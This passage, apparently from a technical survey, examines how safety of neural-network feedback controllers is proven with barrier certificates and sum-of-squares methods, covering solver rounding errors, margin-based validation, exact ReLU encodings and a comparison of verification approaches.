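Sensor errors enter in the same way as drift. If a reading can be wrong by σ, the control input can be wrong by Lσ, provided that L also holds at the slightly displaced state that the network receives. Rounding errors in the network's output and errors in the actuator add directly. Here is one way to spend the 0.105:

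| Source | Assumed size | Extra control error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | period of 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Sensor | readings wrong by up to 0.02 | 0.040 |
| 8-bit output | 256 levels from −2 to 2 | 0.008 |
| Total | | 0.099 |

The plant model can also be wrong. If the true plant is x′ = 1.1x + u, the state at the barrier moves outwards 0.1 faster than the model predicts, which alone uses nearly all of the 0.105. If the true plant is x′ = 2x + u, the closed loop is x′ = 2x − 2 tanh(x), and every non-zero state moves away from the origin. Checking the certificate cannot reveal a wrong plant model, because the certificate is correct for the plant the engineer wrote down.

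For a plant with known non-polynomial terms, Zeng and colleagues suggest enclosing those terms in a Taylor model. For example, a pendulum's equation contains sin(x₁), which differs from the polynomial x₁ − x₁³/6 by at most 0.0084 when |x₁| ≤ 1. The proof then has a second error variable d with its own bound and its own multiplier. At the barrier, d reduces the proof's margin by its bound times the steepness of B in the direction d acts, which may differ from the direction of the control input.

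### Solver output that fails the check

The remaining premise concerns the sums of squares. A semidefinite solver works in floating-point arithmetic and returns an approximate answer. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017) explain in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* that most solvers start from a positive semidefinite Gram matrix that violates the coefficient equations, reduce the violation step by step, and stop when it is small, typically around 10⁻⁸. The polynomial the solver writes as a sum of squares therefore differs slightly from the one in the proof.

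A tiny error in a coefficient can invalidate a sum-of-squares proof. For example, a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ might accept the constant 1 as a sum-of-squares form of 1 − 10⁻⁸x⁴, even though that polynomial is negative whenever |x| > 100.

Roux (2022) gives an example of this kind in a talk on the same work. The task was to find a polynomial P such that a short program never leaves the region P ≥ 0. Each pass of the program replaces x₁ by x₁x₂ and then x₂ by −x₁. The solver returned

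P = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5 × 10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)

and gave no warning. At (2, 1), P is about 3.5. One pass of the program leads to (2, −2), where P is about −18.7.

Other researchers have found such failures in published results and standard tools:

- Roux (2025), in *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications*, reports that a degree-6 polynomial in a published paper does not describe an invariant region, although the paper presents it as one.
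- *Pegasus* (2020), a paper on a tool that searches for invariants, shows a numerically computed barrier that looks correct in a small plot. A larger plot shows trajectories escaping through it.
- Peruffo and colleagues used the SOS package SOSTOOLS on eight benchmarks and obtained candidate barriers for five. The solver Z3, which reasons exactly about polynomials, verified one of the five and found a counterexample to another. It reached the time limit of 60 seconds on the other three.

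The refuted candidate in the last study was for Prajna's two-dimensional system, with more complicated starting and unsafe sets than in his original example. Peruffo and colleagues attribute the three timeouts to coefficients of very different sizes with many decimal digits, which are hard for Z3 to handle. The timeouts do not show that those candidates were wrong.

In *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017) list rounding errors, badly scaled problems and a lack of strict feasibility among the causes of unreliable answers. When a problem lacks strict feasibility, every valid Gram matrix lies on the boundary of the positive semidefinite set, so an arbitrarily small change can make it invalid. Monniaux (2009) states in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach to the Decision of Polynomial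 Inequalities* that the standard reduction from polynomial inequalities generally produces such degenerate problems.

Yang and colleagues describe their method as sound, but they mention no check of the solver's output. Evaluating their first printed barrier directly gives a slightly negative value at one point of the starting disc for which they claim safety.

### Validation by a margin

A solver's answer can still lead to a proof, because a nearby exact answer often exists. Let F be the polynomial in the proof, z the vector of monomials, and Q the Gram matrix from the solver, with s rows. Martin-Dorel and Roux validate Q in three steps:

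1. Check that z produces every monomial of F.
2. Compute a guaranteed bound δ on the difference between the coefficients of F and those of zᵀQz.
3. Check that Q − sδI is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix.

If all three succeed, F is exactly SOS. The coefficient differences can be written as a matrix E whose entries are at most δ in absolute value, so that F = zᵀ(Q + E)z. Adding E to Q lowers vᵀQv by at most sδ for any unit vector v. The third step shows that vᵀQv is at least sδ for every such v, so Q + E is positive semidefinite.

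The solver computes its residual in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so that value is not a guaranteed bound, and δ has to be calculated separately. The third step can use fast floating-point arithmetic if it first lowers the diagonal of the matrix a little more to cover rounding. For matrices of up to 1,000 rows, the extra amount is typically below 10⁻¹⁰, while sδ is about 10⁻⁵. The whole check takes little time compared with the solver.

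In the running example's certificate, the third condition's Gram matrix, written in the monomials 1, x and e, has rows (0.1084, 0, 0), (0, 0.35, −1) and (0, −1, 4). Its smallest eigenvalue, which is the smallest value of vᵀQv for vectors of length 1, is about 0.094. With s = 3, the check still passes with coefficient errors of up to 0.031, about three million times the usual solver error.

A solver that maximises an objective usually leaves no such margin. When γ reaches its limit of 0.375 for B = 1 − x², the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero and the third step fails. Lowering γ to 0.37, with λ = −0.375 and ψ = 2.7, raises that eigenvalue to about 0.004, which is more than enough. The same approach applies to SRLBC, which maximises the size of the starting region. One can set the size slightly below its maximum, then solve again for a matrix with some margin.

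Roux and colleagues build this into the search with a technique called padding, in which the solver looks for a matrix Q such that Q − sδI is positive semidefinite. They report successful preliminary experiments.

In a barrier proof, the solver also produces B and the multipliers. The user can first round their coefficients to fractions and treat the rounded values as exact. For multipliers that must be SOS, the user rounds the Gram matrices instead and must check them separately. Each of the three barrier conditions then concerns a known polynomial F, so the margin test applies.

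### Exact fractions

The other common approach rounds the entries of the Gram matrix Q to fractions, adjusts them so that the coefficient equations hold exactly, and tests in exact arithmetic whether the result is positive semidefinite. This can prove inequalities with no margin if the rounding happens to find an exact solution. But the fractions can become very long during the calculation, which makes the test slow for large matrices.

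Some semidefinite programs have no rational solution. For example, the matrix with rows (1, y) and (y, 2) is positive semidefinite only if y² ≤ 2, and the matrix with rows (y, 2) and (2, 2y) only if y ≥ √2. Both conditions hold only when y = √2, so rounding y to any fraction breaks one of them. *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs* (Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata, 2024) addresses such cases by constructing a system of polynomial equations from the approximate solution.

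Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron (2026), in *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules*, developed a repair that works even when the numerical Gram matrix has no margin. It exploits the fact that the inequality only has to hold on a bounded set. Suppose that the coefficient error in the running example is −10⁻⁸x². No constant makes this polynomial SOS, because it decreases without limit. On the domain, however, x² is at most 2.25, and

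−10⁻⁸x² = 10⁻⁸(2.25 − x²) − 2.25 × 10⁻⁸.

The first term on the right only increases the multiplier φ by 10⁻⁸. The second is a small negative constant, which a slightly smaller ε₁ can offset.

Henrion and colleagues generalise this to any small error polynomial. Whether the repair works depends on how the set is described. It always works for a ball or a box described by quadratic inequalities, such as 2.25 − x² ≥ 0. For the same box written with the linear inequalities 1.5 − x ≥ 0 and 1.5 + x ≥ 0, the required decomposition does not exist at any degree.

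A proof assistant can also check the validation. Martin-Dorel and Roux implemented the margin test in Rocq (then called Coq), so the solver supplies only a candidate Gram matrix and Rocq verifies the proof. In his 2025 talk, Roux shows this implementation proving in 0.46 seconds that a polynomial in three variables with more than 80 terms is non-negative.

The proof of the error bound μ needs the same care, since many network verifiers also use floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) lets the solver use any method of calculation but requires it to output a certificate in fractions, which anyone can check exactly. To prove that a set of linear inequalities has no solution, for instance, the certificate lists non-negative weights that combine them into a contradiction. Adding x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2, each with weight 1, gives the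 contradiction 0 ≤ −1.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search does not show whether the network is safe. The controller with the bump is safe, but the search fails because an inclusion with its true largest error, 0.452, also contains a controller that drives the state just past 1.2.

Some safe systems have no strict barrier, even with a perfect model and no limit on the degree. The undamped oscillator with e = 0 moves in circles around the origin, so a start within 0.5 of the origin never reaches distance 1. Suppose that B satisfied the three conditions. Its minimum would be at least 0 on the circle of radius 0.5 and negative on the circle of radius 1, so it would be 0 on some circle in between. At the point where B reaches that minimum, its derivative along the circle is 0. This is its Lie derivative, so condition 3 fails. With the non-strict inequality LB ≥ λB, a barrier does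 exist. B = 0.5 − x₁² − x₂² works with λ = 0 because it is constant along the motion.

A solver's report that the problem is infeasible is also weak evidence. It is a floating-point result and may be wrong for the same reasons as a claimed solution. Even a verified proof of infeasibility would rule out only barriers and multipliers of the chosen degrees.

To show that a system is unsafe, an engineer needs a trajectory from a starting state to an unsafe one. For the slow digital controller, one line of arithmetic gives that trajectory. For a larger system, the engineer can find a candidate by simulation, then confirm it with a reachability tool that encloses the trajectory with guaranteed error bounds.

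## Proofs that keep the network itself

A surrogate proof applies to the real network only if the error bound μ is correct, and papers that publish such proofs often do not document μ. Several methods avoid this assumption by basing the final proof on the network's weights. They use a polynomial only to find the barrier, or use no polynomial at all.

### Checking a proposed barrier against the network

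*Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations* (Sha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) approximates the controller by a polynomial with a bounded error and uses the approximated system only to propose candidate barriers. SMT solvers then identify which candidates are real barriers. The paper reports that this method was better at finding barriers than the best earlier method on a set of benchmarks.

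Once B is fixed, a solver can test condition 3 by searching the domain for a state where B(x) = 0 and LB(x) ≤ 0, where LB contains the network's full formula. If no such state exists, the condition holds. This query does not contain μ, so a wrong error bound might waste time on bad candidates but cannot lead to a false proof.

In the running example, if the unsafe set began at 0.7, no barrier could prove safety from the inclusion −1.375x ± 0.27. But a search with e = 0 can find the candidate B = 0.36 − x², which passes the check against the real network. At x = 0.6, the velocity is 0.6 − 2 tanh(0.6) ≈ −0.47, so LB is about 0.57.

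A candidate can also fail the check against the real network. Suppose the domain is |x| ≤ 3, the unsafe states begin at 2.5, and the surrogate is the earlier cubic, −1.454x + 0.096x³. With e = 0, the search might return B = 4 − x², because the surrogate moves the state inwards at x = 2 with velocity −0.14. The real network's velocity there is +0.07, so the solver would reject the candidate. A smaller barrier, such as B = 2.89 − x², passes.

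The solver's running time is the main limit. In tests by Mathiesen and colleagues, dReal timed out on most of the three-layer networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) lists the work of Sha and colleagues among the SMT-based approaches that scale poorly with network size.

### One variable per neuron

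For ReLU networks, the SOS program can contain the network exactly. If a neuron has input z and output y, then y = max(0, z) holds exactly when

- y ≥ 0,
- y − z ≥ 0, and
- y(y − z) = 0.

The equation has two solutions, y = 0 and y = z, and only the larger one satisfies the inequalities. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) used this description to include whole networks in SOS proofs. Each hidden neuron gets its own variable yᵢ, and its input zᵢ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's variables plus a constant.

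In a barrier proof, the third SOS condition would then require that

LB − λB − φh − Σ [αᵢyᵢ + βᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ) + τᵢyᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ)] − ε₁

is SOS in x and all the yᵢ. The multipliers αᵢ and βᵢ are SOS, and τᵢ can be any polynomial. The control input inside LB is a linear combination of the last layer's variables. There is no surrogate and no μ, and the description of the network holds for every state, inside or outside the domain.

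Keeping the network in the proof requires more variables. The table compares Gram matrices when the third condition has degree 4, the controller has one output, and the program includes every monomial.

| State variables | Hidden neurons | Rows with one variable per neuron | Rows with a surrogate and one error variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 120 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 946 | 10 |
| 6 | 150 | 12,403 | 36 |

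The last two rows use network sizes from the SRLBC experiments. A surrogate keeps the SOS program small regardless of the network's size, but a larger network makes μ harder to prove.

At degree 2, the Gram matrix has only one more row than there are variables, so a few hundred neurons are manageable. Degree 2 suits linear plants, but a cubic plant raises the degree to 4 even with a quadratic barrier.

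Korda applied the encoding to stability in discrete time, where the plant's state changes in steps. The program looks for a Lyapunov function, a non-negative function V that falls at every step, here by at least ‖x‖². If one exists, every trajectory converges to the origin. Trajectories also cannot leave a region where V stays below a fixed value, so such a region proves safety if it contains the starting set and misses the unsafe set. Korda reports examples with up to 50 state variables, several hundred neurons and up to 30 layers.

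When the proof keeps the network, V can depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state, because a ReLU neuron's output is a continuous function of the state. V can therefore be a different polynomial in each region into which the network divides the state space. In a surrogate proof, V cannot depend on the error variable, because the error may jump.

An exact description of the network does not guarantee that the search will succeed. Take two identical neurons with input z and outputs y₁ and y₂. The three conditions force the outputs to be equal, but the short proof of this,

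(y₁ − y₂)² = −y₁(y₂ − z) − y₂(y₁ − z) ≤ 0,

multiplies pairs of inequalities together. The condition above multiplies each inequality only by an SOS polynomial, and y₁ is not one. Adding such products strengthens the search and enlarges the program.

Korda proved that global stability is undecidable even for a linear plant with a ReLU network, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every such system. The proof builds on an earlier undecidability result for linear systems whose state variables are cut off at −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can reproduce this cut-off, which equals ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. So no algorithm can compute in advance, for every such system, a degree at which the search is certain to find a proof if the system is stable.

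### Smooth neurons

The function tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so a polynomial description of it must be approximate. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple one for y = tanh(x): −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and y(x − y) ≥ 0. The last inequality places y between 0 and x.

This is too loose for the running example. It allows y = 0 at every state, which means no control at all, so no barrier can prove safety from it. On the domain |x| ≤ 1.5, however, tanh(x) is at least 0.6 times x in size, which gives the tighter inequality (y − 0.6x)(x − y) ≥ 0. With B = 1 − x² and the control input −2y, the Lie derivative is −2x² + 4xy, and

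LB + 0.1B − 10(y − 0.6x)(x − y) = 10(y − 0.6x)² + 0.3x² + 0.1.

The right-hand side is a sum of squares with a positive constant, so the proof is complete. It guarantees a velocity of at most −0.2 at x = 1, about twice the inward speed that the line −1.375x with μ = 0.27 guarantees. It also works when the unsafe set begins at 0.7. The inequality allows a range of outputs that narrows to zero width at the origin, whereas the band ±0.27 has the same width everywhere.

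In a deeper network, the factor 0.6 depends on the range of each neuron's input, so someone has to bound those ranges layer by layer first. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, suggest replacing the neuron instead. Their stand-in for tanh is

y = cx / √(1 + c²x²),

which has the same S shape and the same limits of −1 and 1. It satisfies y²(1 + c²x²) = c²x² and xy ≥ 0, and these two conditions describe it exactly. A similar stand-in replaces softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

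The description is exact for a new network trained with these neurons. For an existing tanh network, the proof has to treat the difference between tanh and the stand-in as an error. With c = 1.171, the value that Detailleur and colleagues plot, this difference stays below 0.045 for every x. In the running example, this would give a control error of at most 0.09 and a worst velocity of about −0.43 at x = 1, close to the true −0.523. But a large network would need a separate error variable for every neuron. Detailleur and colleagues leave this use of the stand-ins to later work.

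### The 2025 stability proofs

Detailleur and colleagues tested their method on two discrete-time plants with two state variables each. One was a mass on a spring whose damper and controller used the new smooth neurons. For this system, they used a single SOS program to find a degree-4 Lyapunov function and prove that every starting state converges to the origin.

The other plant was linear but unstable, and its control input had to stay between −1 and 1. Once the second state variable reaches a magnitude of 2, no controller can bring it back, so the aim was to find a large region from which the controller brings the state to the origin. The controller was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons, trained on 62,500 samples to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at each step. Two more neurons enforced the input limit.

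Even a network with twelve neurons leads to a large program. The proof needs 30 variables for the state, the neurons and the control input at both the current and the next step. A full Gram matrix for polynomials of degree 6 would have 5,456 rows, so Detailleur and colleagues used only some of the monomials.

When a stability proof covers only a region, trajectories that leave the region are again a problem. Detailleur and colleagues give the example x⁺ = 2x, where x⁺ is the next state, on the region x² ≤ 1/4. The function V = (x² − 4)²/5 is non-negative and falls at every step taken from that region, although the state doubles each time. V is largest at the origin, so it falls as the state moves away. Their new algorithm therefore searches for V together with a region that trajectories cannot leave, and enlarges the region round by round.

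The procedure stopped after seven rounds. The final region was smaller than the set of states where the original controller's optimisation problem has a solution, but it included some states outside that set. In the last round, the solver reported that one program had no solution, although every program is guaranteed to have one in exact arithmetic. Detailleur and colleagues attribute this to numerical tolerance.

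The printed results show the same limitation. The Lyapunov function from the first test and the function that describes the region in the second both contain small linear terms, with coefficients between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Each function therefore dips slightly below zero next to the origin, where it should have its minimum. This is probably repairable, since the solver's tolerance was 10⁻⁶, but the printed numbers are not exact proofs. The solver's output still has to be validated, even though the argument leaves out μ.

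### Linear bounds on each region

Mazouz and colleagues place linear bounds on the network's outputs in each region, so they need neither a surrogate nor a variable for every neuron. The size of an SOS condition therefore does not depend on the number of neurons, but more state variables require more regions.

Because the network models the whole closed loop, the method suits systems for which no equations are available. The guarantee then applies to the learned model plus Gaussian noise, and does not establish that the real robot behaves like that model.

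When the proven probability of safety was too low, Mazouz and colleagues added a correction to the control input wherever the expected increase of the barrier was too large. For each region, a linear program chooses a constant correction that pushes the predicted next state towards the barrier's minimum. The proven probability reached the target of 0.95 in 25 of the 27 tests that used linear bounds and needed corrections. For the wheeled robot with five state variables, it rose from 0 to about 0.95.

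The corrections also lowered β, the bound on the barrier's expected increase per step, to 10⁻⁶. A thousand steps then reduce the proven probability by only 0.001, whereas most of the uncorrected certificates become useless within a few steps. With smaller regions, a smaller share of them needed correction. For a two-layer pendulum model, all 120 regions needed it, but only 24% did when there were 480.

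In their justification, Mazouz and colleagues wrongly treat every SOS polynomial as convex. For example, (x² − 1)² is SOS but has two separate minima. The correction may therefore not be the best one, but their algorithm recalculates β after applying it, so the guarantee does not depend on the convexity claim.

### Checks without sums of squares

Bound propagation can replace the SMT solver for checking a candidate. Li and colleagues' verifier, for instance, can bound both B and LB on each box of states, using the neural controller itself in LB. LB needs to be positive only on the boxes where B could be 0.

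Vertovec and colleagues developed this approach for neural network barriers. LB then contains the gradient of the barrier network, so they derive linear bounds for the gradient too. They verified larger networks than SMT-based methods could. Their plants have known equations and a bounded control input. The condition requires only that some allowed input keep the state safe, so proving safety for a particular neural controller would mean substituting that controller into the condition.

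*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, by Ren, Xue and colleagues, gives an exact test for barriers made of ReLU neurons. Such a barrier is linear on each of many pieces. Trajectories cannot leave the region B ≥ 0 if and only if the velocity never points outwards on any piece that the boundary crosses. A failed test therefore shows that the certificate is invalid, but the system may still be safe.

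Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for an invariant set without using a barrier polynomial. The simplest candidate is a box, but a box in position and velocity rarely works, because a state at the upper position limit with positive velocity immediately leaves the box. They train an invertible neural network to change the coordinates until a fixed box looks invariant. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that every state in the box moves to a state in the box.

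This worked for all 45 controllers that Song and colleagues tried: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a cart and pole, and 5 for a simplified aircraft with six state variables. When they held the controllers fixed, a method designed to train a controller and its certificate together found no invariant set for any of the 45.

The search counted as a success if it found any invariant set, and the set did not have to cover a required starting set. For the aircraft, the sets had at most 0.025% of the intended volume. On average, they were at least as wide as intended along three of the six coordinates and narrower along the other three. But they filled only about 0.3% of the box around them, so they must be very thin in some slanted direction. The proof also covers only the moments when the controller reads the state, so motion between readings needs a separate bound.

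### Whether sums of squares suit neural controllers

Song and colleagues argue that SOS methods do not suit neural controllers because these methods assume equations that are polynomial or similarly tractable, and a network's equations are not. The argument is correct for a tanh network inserted directly into an SOS program, but not for ReLU networks, which Korda's inequalities describe exactly. It also leaves out surrogates. Song and colleagues did not run an SOS method on their 45 systems.

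The surrogate results count against the claim to different degrees. SRLBC and NBCRL handled up to 12 state variables, but both could retrain a controller that failed, whereas Song and colleagues take the controller as given. The SRLBC paper also gives no error bounds for its benchmarks. A 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues is closer, since it uses SOS to verify learned barriers for systems with neural controllers. The best counterexample is probably Zeng and colleagues' study of Bayesian controllers. They checked the distance between network and polynomial over the whole domain and succeeded with up to seven state variables, without retraining. Their networks were small, with 16 hidden neurons in the scaling tests, compared with 24 to 128 for Song and colleagues.

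So the claim is too strong, though large, fixed networks remain a weak spot for SOS proofs. Which method to try first depends mostly on the plant and the network:

- **A small ReLU controller and a polynomial plant** favour one variable per neuron. There is no error bound to prove, and a linear plant allows networks of a few hundred neurons.
- **A larger or smooth controller and a polynomial plant with few state variables** favour a surrogate, because the SOS program does not grow with the network.
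- **A plant known only through a learned model** favours linear bounds on regions.
- **A fixed controller on a plant with non-polynomial equations** favours bound propagation, especially if any invariant set around the operating point will do.

If an engineer can already write down a safe rule for choosing actions, VerSAILLE avoids the search for a barrier altogether.

For larger controllers, combining these methods may work better than using any one alone. One could find B with a surrogate, as Sha and colleagues do, but check it with bound propagation instead of an SMT solver. The proof would not need μ. This approach could also be used to test SRLBC's second Van der Pol barrier if the network's weights were available.

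These recommendations are based on how the methods work, because no study seems to have tested them on the same network, plant and sets. Mazouz and colleagues test on pendulums and cart-poles, as do Song and colleagues, but Mazouz's group bounds a probability for a noisy learned model, while Song's group proves invariance for a known model. Korda, like Detailleur and colleagues, proves stability in discrete time, while SRLBC is used to prove safety in continuous time. The methods therefore cannot be ranked by running time or success rate.
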